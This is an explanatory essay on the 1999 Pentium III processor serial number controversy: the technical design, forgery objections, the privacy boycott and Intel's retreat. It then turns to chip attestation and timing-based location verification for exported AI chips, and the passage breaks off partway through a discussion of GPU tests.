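# The Pentium III serial number protest of 1999 and what it implies for identifying and locating AI chips

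## How the Pentium III serial number worked and what Intel wanted from it

The processor serial number (PSN) was a unique 96-bit number that software could read from Intel's Pentium III, a personal computer processor that went on sale at the end of February 1999. Intel announced the feature on 20 January 1999, and privacy groups called a boycott in response. The dispute is relevant again because the United States Congress is considering rules that would make exported AI chips verifiable after their sale.

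An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, and operators usually install thousands of them together in data centres. Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep the most advanced ones out of China through export controls, which restrict what companies may sell to which countries and buyers. However, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The proposed Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Some of the possible checks rely on a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in a chip or its firmware (the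 software built into a device) that helps to check or enforce a rule about the chip's use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) counts location verification among these mechanisms. The PSN was far simpler, but it raised a question that also applies to any such check, which is whether someone at a distance can trust what software reports about a chip.

### A number that software could read

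Intel added the serial number to the information available through CPUID, an instruction its processors already had. Programs use CPUID to find out what kind of processor they are running on. A program selects the information it wants by putting a value into EAX, one of the processor's registers (small storage slots inside the chip). It then executes CPUID and reads the result from the registers.

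The programmers' guide that Intel (1999) issued in March describes how a program reads the serial number. When the program runs the CPUID instruction with the value 1 in EAX, the processor returns a 32-bit signature that encodes its type, family, model and revision, and is the same for every Pentium III of the same model and revision. With the value 3, a Pentium III returns another 64 bits in two other registers, and these differ from chip to chip. The program puts the signature in front of these 64 bits to form the 96-bit number, which Intel wanted programs to display as six groups of four hexadecimal digits. On the first Pentium IIIs the signature is 0000-067x, where x is the revision, so only the last four groups distinguished one chip from another. Those groups were ample, since 64 bits allow about 18 billion billion values. The later edition of the general CPUID guide, Intel (2001),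 gives the same layout.

Intel set the 64 bits during manufacture. In *Re: Pentium III*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Lemos (1999) wrote that the company would fuse the number only onto chips that had passed testing. Nobody could change it after that. Any ordinary application could read the number by executing CPUID, which requires no special privilege. Intel told programmers not to assume that the number was unique by itself, because a processor running outside its recommended specification might return a wrong number or one that duplicated another chip's.

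A website could get a Pentium III's serial number only if a program on the user's own machine executed CPUID and passed on the result. The chip sent nothing by itself. Intel (1999) made this point in the readme file for its software for switching the number off, and added that almost all browsers warned users before they downloaded executable software. Many people nevertheless came to believe that the chip broadcast its number to the internet, and some of the early coverage encouraged this. Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* described a number "supposed to be transferred over the Internet for security reasons".

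The browser's warning in effect required users to decide whether they trusted the site. Users who said yes could not run the program while withholding the serial number from it. Software that users installed in the ordinary way gave no such warning. The processor did not send the number on its own, but any program that could reach both the processor and the network could send it.

### The uses Intel promoted and the uses it declined

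Intel was open about its commercial motive. *Intel sees one trillion dollars in industry e-commerce revenues by 2002* (ITWeb, 1999) reported the company's forecast of a billion connected PCs and quoted Intel executive Paul Otellini calling the internet "the single most important growth driver in the computer industry". People who feared fraud would buy less online, and presumably have less reason to buy a new PC. Intel's response was a plan it called the "Trusted, Connected PC", with the serial number as the first building block. Tom's Hardware listed two others that Intel planned for 1999: a hardware generator of random numbers, which cryptography needs, and a service to protect the start-up of computers on company networks.

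Intel mainly wanted the number to give online sellers an additional way to recognise customers and to help companies manage their computers. Intel's *Pentium III Xeon Processor Launch* (1999), a press release for the server version of the chip, told corporate managers that they could track machines on their networks more easily and control access to sensitive data. The programmers' guide described smaller uses, such as protecting backups or telling help desk callers apart. Intel told programmers that the number, "combined with other qualifiers", could help to identify a user, but did not tell them that the number alone would be enough.

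Outsiders thought the serial number had two other obvious uses, but Intel turned both down. Thieves were hijacking lorries full of processors, sometimes killing the drivers, and a public list of stolen serial numbers would have let any buyer check a chip before paying for it. Dishonest traders were also selling slower processors as faster ones, and a list matching each number to the chip's rated speed would have exposed them. Tom's Hardware reported that Intel planned no such list and did not intend the number to combat relabelling. Intel also promised not to record which consumer had which processor, and *Intel Pentium III* (Shimpi, 1999) quotes its official answer that it would not "entertain any offers to develop such a list".

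A register of stolen chips would have needed only the serial numbers in each missing shipment, not the names of consumers, but a company under attack for tracking its customers would understandably want to avoid registers of any kind. The number was bad at identifying people, yet Intel promoted it for that purpose and declined to use it for tracing goods, which it might have done rather well.

### Why a shop could not trust the number

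Suppose a bookshop lets a customer tie her account to her PC. When she registers, a small program from the shop runs on her machine, reads the processor's serial number and sends it to the shop, which stores it with her password. At every later login, the program reads the number again and the shop compares it with the stored one. If a thief steals the password and tries it from his own computer, the program sends a different number and the shop rejects the login.

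Now suppose the thief also knows her serial number. The shop has no direct contact with the processor. It receives only 96 bits from a program on a computer the thief controls, and he can alter the program to send her number instead of his own. The shop then receives a message identical to the one her computer would send.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier published this objection in *Intel's Processor ID* (1999), six days after Intel's announcement. He compared the scheme to a national identity card that merchants are not allowed to examine, so they must ask the customer for the number and accept whatever answer they get. The number in the processor might be genuine and permanent, but the software that read it was not trustworthy, and a patched operating system could supply a false number as easily as an altered shopping program could. He concluded that he could not use the scheme to build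 a secure system for identification, copy protection or online commerce.

The thief could also get the number fairly easily. Oram (1999), in *Intel Flap Raises Challenges Concerning Privacy and Authentication*, imagined a dishonest administrator at one website who collects a customer's number during a purchase and then uses it elsewhere in her name. Every site that asked for the number would receive the same one, and the customer could not change it after a leak as she could a password, because it was fused into her processor.

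Intel's partial answer was to advise websites to have the downloaded program execute CPUID directly, rather than through other software on the PC, and to keep the program on the machine only as long as it needed to run. This reduces the opportunity for tampering but does not eliminate it, because the program still runs on the thief's computer. To eliminate it, the chip would have to prove its identity with a secret that never leaves the chip, as later chips do.

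An editorial in the chip industry's trade press took a milder view that February. It accepted that hackers would probably learn to forge the numbers, but argued that a thief who had previously needed only a login and a password would now also need the right serial number and a working forgery of it. It considered the number a slight improvement on existing security, and said websites and software makers could use it well or badly. The editorial also saw little added value for company inventories, since firms could already store an asset number on the hard disk or use a machine's network address.

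Both sides accept that the number could be forged, but they disagree about whether the extra security was worth its drawbacks. Schneier expected criminals to get round the number while people who knew no better lost their privacy. If a shop treats the number as one check among several, the milder view seems right, and it fits Intel's advice to combine the number with other evidence. If a shop accepts the number as proof of who is connecting, Schneier's objection is decisive. His argument is consistent with the use he favoured, the register of stolen chips, because there the buyer checks a machine in his own hands and wants the true answer.

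The serial number would have caused difficulties for honest customers too. *Identify the user, not the processor*, a column from February 1999, observed that commerce requires identifying a person, but the serial number identifies a component. Families and flatmates share computers, people buy new ones, and some machines, as Oram noted, contain more than one processor. The bookshop in the example would have to let its customer register several numbers and remove old ones, and an impostor could try to exploit each of these procedures.

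### How the off switch worked

Intel also gave owners a way to stop software from reading the number. Once a program sets a particular bit in one of the processor's control registers to 1, CPUID no longer returns the serial number. Only resetting the processor clears the bit, which in practice means restarting the PC. This prevented a program from quietly turning the number back on, but it also meant that an owner who had disabled the number had to reboot before visiting an online shop that required it.

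With the serial number switched off, CPUID still returned the signature of a Pentium III and a flag showing that no serial number was available. A software company could therefore have written a program that refused to run on any Pentium III whose owner had switched the number off, though this would have annoyed many customers.

Every reset made the number readable again, so something had to switch it off each time the PC started. Intel offered two ways to do this. The first was the control utility, a Windows program with an on-screen icon that showed whether the number was on or off. According to Intel's readme, the number was on by default until someone installed the utility, which then turned it off by default. The utility would also remember the owner's choice and reapply it at each start, according to the official answers that Shimpi quotes. The second was an on/off setting in the BIOS,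 the program that starts a PC before its operating system loads.

Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, showed that a software supplier could read the serial number on a PC whose owner had switched it off, without the owner knowing. He wrote the report for Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK), a British campaign group that had met Intel's representatives in early February 1999. The control utility could run only after Windows had begun to start. Until then, Windows could read the number, and so could any installed program that had asked Windows to run one of its components during start-up. The supplier needed only a restart, which was a normal part of installing software.

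A BIOS setting could close this gap by disabling the number before Windows loaded. PC makers did not have to provide the setting, but Intel recommended that they do so and that they leave the number on by default. The one-way switch partly explains this default. If the BIOS had disabled the number, the Windows utility could not have turned it back on, and owners who wanted to use it would have had to go into the BIOS. Leaving it on let owners choose in Windows, which more of them could do, but left the gap open for everyone who did not change the BIOS setting. Gladman expected that most owners would not change it, because they would lack either the option or the confidence to do so.

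Gladman thought the utility would probably deter ethical software suppliers, but not unethical suppliers, malicious hackers, virus writers, or police and intelligence agencies. The BIOS setting would also deter unethical suppliers, because tampering with the BIOS risked disabling the customer's PC, but it would do little against the others. He thought Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 almost certainly made it an offence to read the number against the owner's wishes. He put little weight on this protection, because those most likely to try were hackers, who would ignore the law, and agencies, which the law often exempts.

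Gladman saw real benefits in the serial number, including some added protection against fraud, and real risks. Someone might use it to link the different pseudonyms under which a person wrote from one PC, which could be dangerous for political speakers in repressive countries. A software company might tie its product to one processor, so that it would no longer work for a lawful owner who bought a new PC. Gladman did not try to weigh the benefits against the risks, and argued that much of the public debate missed the point by doing so, because the decision belonged to the PC's owner. Intel had made that decision for owners, perhaps unintentionally, by introducing the feature without adequate consultation. His group did not object to a serial number in principle, but asked manufacturers to sell every Pentium III PC with a BIOS setting for it, to leave the number off at first, and to tell buyers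 about the benefits and risks before they paid.

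## The protest, Intel's concessions and the removal of the serial number

Intel had already changed its plans once by the time it met Gladman's group in early February 1999. It announced the serial number on 20 January. On 22 January Edward Markey, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' consumer protection subcommittee, urged the company to reconsider. Intel also met two critics that week: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, and Junkbusters, a New Jersey company that lobbied on technology issues. On 25 January EPIC, Junkbusters and Privacy International, a London group, called a boycott, using a parody of the "Intel Inside" logo that read "Big Brother Inside".

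Intel gave way about four hours later, according to an Associated Press report in *P3* (1999), a mailing-list message from a subscriber called Xena - Warrior Princess. The company promised free software for turning the serial number off and said that chips not yet produced would have it off by default. Howard High, an Intel spokesman, told Computerworld New Zealand that the company had made the decision "this morning", after the previous week's meeting.

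Intel was reacting to bad publicity, and perhaps to politicians, rather than to lost sales. The Pentium III was not yet on sale, and four hours was too short for a boycott of Intel's other products to hurt its sales. The timing was also awkward for the Clinton administration, because one of its officials was due to open talks in Europe that same Monday over a new EU privacy law. The law could have stopped businesses there from sending personal data to American companies.

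The organisers did not call off the boycott. Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, told CNNfn that the new default was obviously better but he wanted to see the technical details (*Intel reacts to privacy issue*, 1999). He called the chips Intel had already made "toxic hardware" and thought the company should destroy them.

### What the groups wanted

Gladman's group made the most modest demand, since it would have accepted a serial number that was off by default. EPIC and its partners wanted Intel to change the chip itself. Their website, quoted in *Intel Chip ID and Privacy* (Brand, 1999), called on Intel to disable the number during production and "to recall all existing Pentium III chips". They also threatened to extend the boycott to any PC maker that shipped a Pentium III with the number inside.

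There was a precedent for a recall. As Brand pointed out, Intel had dismissed an arithmetic flaw in an earlier Pentium as unimportant in 1994, but then recalled the chip. However, that flaw produced wrong answers, whereas the serial number worked as Intel intended.

On 28 January Intel executives met the boycott's organisers for two hours but, Tech Monitor reported, failed to satisfy them. The same day, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy and Technology and two consumer groups wrote to Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett. In the letter, which the ACLU published with *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), they objected to the number "whether the default is on or off". They asked Intel to revisit the plan and offered to discuss other ways of making online commerce secure, but did not ask for a recall.

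By the eve of the launch, the ACLU had hardened its position, and its associate director, Barry Steinhardt, was calling for Intel to withdraw the chip, according to The Irish Times' *Privacy groups make most noise about new Pentium III*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an internet rights group in San Francisco, was less alarmed and had not sought a recall. Its programme director doubted that websites would demand the number and risk driving visitors away. He still wanted Intel to stop the number from being transmitted at all, because a virus or a hacker might turn the feature back on after the user had turned it off.

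Most of these groups thought changing the default was not enough, because a default protects only people who are free to keep it. If a bank or shop refused to serve customers whose serial number was switched off, those customers would switch it on. Such a refusal would have made little commercial sense in 1999, when hardly anyone owned a Pentium III, but Intel had said it planned to put the number in all its PC chips over time.

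### The dispute over who controlled the default

Intel's January concession began to look weaker on 17 February, when the company said at a preview of the new chip that many makers of consumer PCs were shipping them with the control utility set to "off", and that the utility was not an issue for corporate PCs. Catlett called this "sleight of hand", because PC makers had always controlled the default and Intel had promised something it could not deliver. High replied in CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) that every PC maker would have the utility, and those who did not install it in time would supply it on a CD.

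Catlett had the stronger argument. The utility did start in the "off" position, as High said, but after every restart the processor left the number readable until a program disabled it. In January Intel had seemed to promise a change to the chips it had not yet made. Instead it supplied a program on a CD that somebody had to install, and if nobody did, the serial number stayed readable. Catlett alleged that Intel had set out to deceive people, but the company may simply have announced its concession before working out how to carry it out.

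Intel conceded a little more around the launch. It told PC makers that they could ship new computers with the number turned off, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Privacy rights threatened by Intel's new computer chip* (1999). IBM indicated that it would disable the number in the BIOS, which was closer to what Gladman had recommended.

On 26 February, the day of the launch, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Action, Private Citizen and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. They argued that Intel had deceived the public by presenting the number as a security feature without mentioning privacy. They asked the FTC to halt shipments, require PC makers to securely disable the number in chips they already had, and investigate the privacy issues. Tech Monitor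 reported that the agency had indicated it would seriously consider the complaint.

The FTC does not appear to have ruled on the serial number. Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested in March that a ruling might come out of the agency's existing case against Intel, but that case concerned competition. The FTC had accused Intel of using its monopoly power to deny three companies technical information they needed to build computers around its processors. The agency's case summary, *In the Matter of Intel Corporation, a corporation*, says the August 1999 consent order settled that accusation and does not mention the serial number.

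### Two demonstrations against the off switch

A few days before the launch, the German computer magazine *c't* announced that its processor specialist, Andreas Stiller, had found a way for software to turn the number back on and read it without the user's knowledge. Intel had said that turning it back on required a restart, which the user would presumably notice.

Computerworld New Zealand reported several responses from Intel. One spokesman conceded that people with malicious intent could hack the control utility like any other program, but said it was unclear what the magazine had done. Another said somebody at *c't* had told Intel that the method worked in theory but that nobody had carried it out. The World Socialist Web Site, by contrast, reported that Stiller had switched on a computer's serial number remotely. Intel also pointed out that the utility checked the number every 15 seconds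 and disabled it again if necessary. This offered little protection, because a program needs only a tiny fraction of a second to copy the number once it is readable.

On 10 March, Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999), a Montreal company that was developing privacy software, put on its website a small program by one of its programmers, Mario Contestabile. The program retrieved the serial number and stored it in a cookie, a small file that websites use to recognise returning visitors, while Intel's utility still showed the number as off. Owners therefore could not rely on the utility's display. Zero-Knowledge's commercial interest in this result matters little, because any Pentium III owner could repeat the test.

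Intel responded in April by calling Symantec, the maker of the Norton antivirus software, rather than by fixing the utility. According to John Markoff in the *New York Times*, an Intel executive described the demonstration on the call as "hostile code". Symantec agreed that the demonstration met the definition of a Trojan horse, a malicious program that poses as a harmless one, and added it to its list of threats. Norton users who visited Zero-Knowledge's page then got a virus warning.

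Symantec had some grounds for this, since the program overrode a setting the user had chosen. But visitors to that page had come to test their own computers, and blocking one known program did not stop others that might use the same method. Austin Hill, Zero-Knowledge's president, complained of a "shoot the messenger" approach and said his company had posted the program only after it was clear that Intel would not close the gap. According to InternetNews' *Zero Knowledge Systems*, the quarrel helped the little-known company raise $12 million that September.

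The demonstrations strengthened the case for changing the hardware. After the second one, EPIC repeated its call for a recall, and Catlett said Intel must remove the number permanently.

### Arizona, China and the European Parliament

Steve May, a Republican in Arizona's House of Representatives, announced on 27 January that he was preparing a bill against processor serial numbers. GayToday's *Intel Chip Ban to be Introduced in Arizona* reported that Intel then sought a meeting with him. According to a news summary that Hettinga (1999) forwarded to several mailing lists in *Arizona to ban Pentium IIIs?*, the bill would have banned the sale in Arizona of chips with serial numbers and computers containing them. It would also have barred state agencies from buying them and banned their manufacture in the state, where Intel had two chip factories. The factories gave May some leverage, but they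 also gave other legislators a good reason to vote against the bill. The ban does not seem to have become law.

The Chinese government treated the serial number as a national security issue rather than a consumer privacy issue, as it later did with Nvidia's AI chips in 2025. Tech Monitor cited a report that a Chinese ministry had warned against connecting Pentium III machines directly to the internet. High responded that, as far as he knew, Intel could still sell the machines to the Chinese government if the number was disabled.

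On 25 August, the Chinese army's newspaper published a fuller account, *The Wolf Has Come* (Cao, 1999). According to Cao, the Ministry of Information Industry had ordered Chinese computer makers to disable the serial number. Government agencies, banks, telecommunications companies, the military and other critical sectors also had to disable it in any Pentium III computer they bought, and even then could use the computer only on its own or on an internal network. Cao is not a careful source, since the same article says the United States disabled Iraq's computers with an "information bomb" in the Gulf War. But the rule against direct internet connections matches the earlier report. Cao also argued more broadly that China depended too heavily on Intel chips and Microsoft's Windows and should develop its own operating system.

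In Europe, the serial number came up in a study for the European Parliament's technology assessment office, STOA. The Dutch trade paper Computable reported that the STOA committee wanted a detailed investigation of the chip, but its source was a working document by one outside expert, Franck Leprévost of the Technical University of Berlin. The document carried a notice that it did not necessarily represent the Parliament's views, and the Parliament had made no decision about the chip.

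Leprévost (1999), in *Encryption and cryptosystems in electronic surveillance*, recommended that the Parliament's committees immediately call on American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, to explain their role in creating the serial number, and commission independent experts to assess the risks of surveillance and forgery. Depending on the first results, the committees might then "consider legal measures" to keep chips with such numbers out of European computers. Leprévost assumed that the agencies had played some part but offered no evidence of it. His worry about forgery was better founded. He wrote that online shops could not use the numbers to identify customers if somebody could clone them, which is close to Schneier's objection.

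### Why Intel left the number out of its next chip

Intel kept the serial number in the Pentium III throughout the protest. On 27 April 2000, *Wired* reported that the company would leave it out of its next processor, code-named Willamette. Intel confirmed this a week later and said the Pentium III would keep the number, according to Nextgov's *Intel* (2000). The timing alone does not show that the boycott led to the decision.

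There is little sign that the protest worked by costing Intel money. There seem to be no sales figures showing how many buyers avoided the Pentium III because of the serial number. An informal poll of *Windows Magazine* readers drew hundreds of replies. *The Scoop*, a computing newsletter, reported that most respondents swore their next PC would have a processor from Intel's rival AMD unless Intel removed the number or let owners disable it in hardware. But angry readers are the most likely to answer such a poll, and many people who threaten to switch don't. Intel also made about 85 per cent of the world's computer processors and planned to spend more than $300 million on advertising the Pentium III.

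Investors seemed unworried. CBS News' *Intel Bows To Privacy Concerns* reported that Intel's shares rose slightly on the day of the boycott, to about $129. On 18 February, after more than three weeks of bad publicity, they were at $128.75. Many things move a share price, so these figures cannot rule out a small loss of sales, but they are not evidence of a large one.

The boycott could still have worked by damaging Intel's reputation. The best evidence is the *Wired* report, *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette* (McCullagh, 2000), which quoted an anonymous source at Intel as saying that the gains from the planned security features "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep". The source said a management committee had made the decision after hearing from marketing, privacy and engineering staff who opposed the features.

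An Intel spokesman denied that pressure from privacy groups had led to the decision to remove the serial number, The Register reported in *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000). Intel said that newer technologies were better suited to security and to tracking equipment, and cited those of an industry alliance it belonged to. When pressed, the spokesman admitted to "an element of negativity" around serial numbers.

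The official explanation has two weaknesses. An Intel insider gave The Register a list of the better technologies, including smartcards, digital signatures and digital certificates (electronic documents used to prove someone's identity), but The Register observed that all of them had existed before the Pentium III. McCullagh's source also said that Willamette would lack hardware support for digital certificates, a feature banks would have liked. Leaving it out was odd if Intel was only replacing a crude method of identification with a better one, but makes more sense if the company wanted to avoid anything that might set off another campaign.

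But the serial number had also failed commercially. Another Intel spokesman told The Register that the number "just wasn't picked up by the security guys", although some people who managed company computers might use it. A Microsoft spokesman said his company had never used it and knew of no software company that had. Yet in January 1999, one reason May gave for his ban was that Microsoft and other Intel partners planned to build the number into their products.

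The protest probably contributed to this failure. Once Intel had agreed to distribute a utility that turned the number off, software companies and websites could not count on reading it even from Pentium III owners. But the number would have been of limited use even without the protest, because older PCs and AMD machines did not have one, and anyone who used it had to allow for forgeries.

The anonymous account fits the evidence best because it includes both the weak benefits and the damage to Intel's reputation. Bad publicity alone had not made Intel drop the number, which stayed in the Pentium III through a boycott, a complaint to the FTC and a Chinese government order. Lack of use alone is not a convincing reason either, because Intel had already developed the feature and could probably have carried it over to the next chip at little cost. The account comes from one unnamed person, but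 the official spokesmen conceded most of it by admitting both the "negativity" and the lack of interest. If banks and software companies had depended on the number by 2000, Intel would have had a reason to put up with the criticism for longer.

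## From serial numbers to chips that prove their identity and location

Computer hardware carried identifiers that software could read before the Pentium III, and much more did so afterwards. Sun Microsystems, whose workstations were common in universities and engineering firms, had long given each machine a "host ID", which software companies used to tie a licence to one machine. Sun kept the number in a small removable chip rather than in the processor, so owners could move it to a new machine when the old one broke. Some owners also learned to rewrite the number.

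Ordinary PCs also had usable identifiers. Two days after Intel's announcement, the Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn (1999) told a cryptography mailing list in *Re: Intel announcements at RSA '99* that he did not understand the fuss. He wrote that a fairly simple routine could already combine the serial numbers in a PC's BIOS and add-on devices into an identifier with much the same properties as Intel's.

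Some of Intel's earlier processors had a serial number too. Magee (1999), in *Unique serial number exists in all 25 micron Intel chips*, quoted an anonymous Intel designer as saying that nearly every chip made with the company's 0.25-micron process had one, including the Pentium II and the cheaper Celeron. Intel said only that it had put prototype circuitry into some of these chips for testing and disabled it during manufacture, though it admitted that one batch of laptop processors had missed this step. By either account, Intel was selling chips with the circuitry before it told the public. An opinion piece in The Register, *Intel the Chipzilla just naive about PSN*, suggested that the number was originally meant to catch relabelled chips, a use that Intel later rejected.

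### Why other identifiers met less protest

Some identifiers drew no protest partly because people had never heard of them. *Hardware-Based ID, Rights Management, and Trusted Systems* (Weinberg, 2000) describes two identifiers that caused trouble once people learned how companies were using them. Microsoft's Word and Excel put the unique number of a PC's network card into the documents they created, and the Windows 98 registration program sent that number to Microsoft along with the user's name and address. RealNetworks' music player reported which CDs a user played, under a number that the company could match to an email address. Both companies backed down after bad publicity. Network cards had carried unique numbers for years without much complaint, so people evidently objected to companies linking the numbers to individuals.

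Weinberg also explains why Intel's number was more worrying than either of these. Microsoft's identifier pointed to a particular computer only if it had a network card, and only RealNetworks used its own number. Any website could have asked for the processor serial number, and unrelated companies could have used it to combine their records.

The next big scheme met a protest. In October 1999 Intel, Microsoft, IBM, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which in 2001 published the specification for a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM sits on a PC's main circuit board and stores secret keys. It can also record which software the PC loads as it starts, and sign that record so that someone at a distance can check it. In 2002 the security researcher Ross Anderson warned that media and software companies could use the TPM to refuse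 service to PCs running programs they had not approved. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing".

The specification did include privacy protections. The owner had to activate the TPM. Each TPM had a permanent key that identified it, but it signed messages to websites with other keys, which the owner could create as needed, so two sites could not match their records by comparing keys. However, an intermediary had to vouch for these other keys and could tell which TPM each belonged to. In 2003 the alliance's successor, the Trusted Computing Group, added direct anonymous attestation, a method that lets a TPM show it is genuine without revealing which one it is. The protest faded, and since 2021 Microsoft has required a TPM for Windows 11. The privacy protections probably helped, but it also helped that TPMs were useful to their owners,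 for example in encrypting a laptop's disk, and that the lockout Anderson feared did not arrive on the scale he described.

Intel returned to serial numbers in about 2013, when it gave its Xeon server processors a Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN). Like the Pentium III's serial number, it is permanent and differs from chip to chip, but ordinary programs cannot read it. Only software with the privileges of the operating system's core can, and only after the number has been enabled. According to Intel's programming manual, the number is off by default, and the BIOS should let the owner opt in. An inventory program can then read the number once and lock it until the next restart. In practice, the default offers less protection on many servers, because Linux tries to enable the number at startup unless the BIOS has locked it. Linux then shows the number only to administrators.

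The PPIN is controlled by a BIOS setting that is off by default, which is close to what Gladman's group had asked for in 1999. The buyers were also different. A company that runs ten thousand servers wants to know which processor keeps failing, and that information doesn't reveal anyone's shopping habits. The PPIN caused no public dispute comparable to the one over the Pentium III.

### How attestation works

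Anyone who controls the software can easily forge the PPIN, as they could the 1999 number. Kuhn described the remedy in his message of January 1999. He thought Intel had gone only half way, and that the important step would be to put a pair of cryptographic keys into the processor, certified by the manufacturer, that no software, including the operating system, could access without restriction. Cheating would then require sophisticated attacks on the hardware instead of a software patch.

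Digital signatures are the basis of attestation, a chip's proof of its identity or state. The chip's maker gives each chip a secret key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to one of its genuine chips. When the customer in the 1999 bookshop example logs in, the shop sends her computer a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs this number with its secret key and returns the signature with the certificate. The shop uses the chip's public key to check the signature, and the maker's public key to check the certificate. It should also check whether the maker has revoked the certificate, for example because the secret key leaked.

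A thief once needed only to copy a 96-bit serial number, but now he needs the chip's secret key to sign each new challenge. Altering the programs on his own computer does not give him that key, and a recording of an old reply is useless because the challenge has changed. This answers Schneier's objection that a remote shop could not trust the software reporting the number. It does not stop a thief from planting a program on the customer's PC and having her chip sign for him.

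Attestation makes the privacy problem of 1999 worse in one respect, because a signature ties records firmly to one chip, whereas a user could in principle supply a false serial number. Weinberg argued that sellers did not need a common identifier, since cryptography could give each customer separate credentials that nobody could link together. Direct anonymous attestation later did something similar for the TPM. An export check cannot use that solution, because if a regulator could learn only that some genuine chip had replied from Singapore, a smuggler could keep one chip there to answer for a thousand in China.

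Chipmakers added attestation to AI chips for commercial reasons. Cloud customers wanted to confirm that a distant machine was genuine and properly configured before sending it confidential data. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, calls its H100 the first graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work) to support this "confidential computing". Nvidia had to write new secure firmware for it and set up procedures for verifying attestations. *Confidential compute attestation overview*, a guide from the cloud company io.net, lists Trusted Computing Group specifications among the standards that Nvidia's system uses, so the system descends fairly directly from the TPM. Intel is involved again too, with a service that verifies the attestations of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips (Intel, 2026).

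### How the timing of a reply limits where a chip can be

Attestation identifies a chip but does not show where it is. Satellite navigation cannot locate most chips inside data centres because its signals are too weak to reach them. The signals are also easy to fake, for as little as about $200 according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The report favours timing a chip's replies to locate it.

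A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to travel out and back, so the greatest possible distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

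If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km from the landmark. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a company in Singapore and the landmark server is also there. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 milliseconds to reply through fibre. A reply in 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the server, which rules out Shenzhen and the rest of China. The chip could still be outside Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also within 500 km. Even a reply in 1 millisecond would only place the chip within 100 km, and the Malaysian state of Johor is about a kilometre away across a causeway. More landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one, but they would hardly separate two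 data centres on opposite sides of the causeway.

IAPS considers finding a chip anywhere in the world much harder than showing that it is not in a restricted country. The easier task matters most for export controls on China, but it would be less useful if the rules treated Singapore and Malaysia differently.

A dishonest owner who controls the network around the chip can delay its reply for as long as he likes, but he cannot make it arrive before the signal has had time to travel. Nor can he prepare the reply in advance, because the chip has to receive the random challenge before it can sign it. Delay therefore only makes the circle larger. It cannot make a chip in Shenzhen look as though it must be near Singapore. It can make a chip in Singapore look as though it might be in China, but the owner has no reason to want that. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*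 (2025) adds that a chip whose possible area covers half the globe would attract suspicion.

This protection depends on using the signal's top speed, not its usual speed. Ordinary internet traffic is slow and takes detours, so an inspector who assumed a typical speed would draw a smaller circle. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could use "dark fibre", private lines free of the usual congestion, to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. That would fool an inspector who had assumed typical delays, but a reply from Shenzhen over a private line of ordinary fibre would still take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio waves travel through air at nearly the full speed of light, so a radio link could lower the minimum to about 17 milliseconds, which still rules out a reply in 5 milliseconds.

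The cautious circle can cause false alarms for honest owners. If a chip in Singapore has a poor connection and takes 30 milliseconds to reply, the delay is too long to show that it is outside China. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies frequent false alarms as a potential problem. The remedy is to place landmarks close to the data centres that need checking. If the chip does the timing, the landmarks must also prove their own identity. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip designer Rambus points out that a private data centre could otherwise impersonate a nearby server, and the chip would wrongly confirm that it was in the right place.

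### Tests on real AI chips

Engineers have built prototypes of the timing check for Nvidia's H100, but public accounts of them give few details. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary" and successful. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that a demonstration used servers from Google's cloud as landmarks, which suggests that a network of landmarks would not need new buildings. Neither account gives the number of chips, the distances or the errors. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km), but presents this as a property of the method, not as a result from the H100. The prototypes are good evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but we can infer little from them about how precise the check would be.

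*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives better figures, from tests on rented GPUs in June 2026. Alpay and Alpay first timed messages from a rented machine, supposedly in Sofia, to 30 public reference points. The tightest limit placed the machine within 3,168 km of one of these points, which was enough to rule out nine of eleven false locations, but not Reykjavik.

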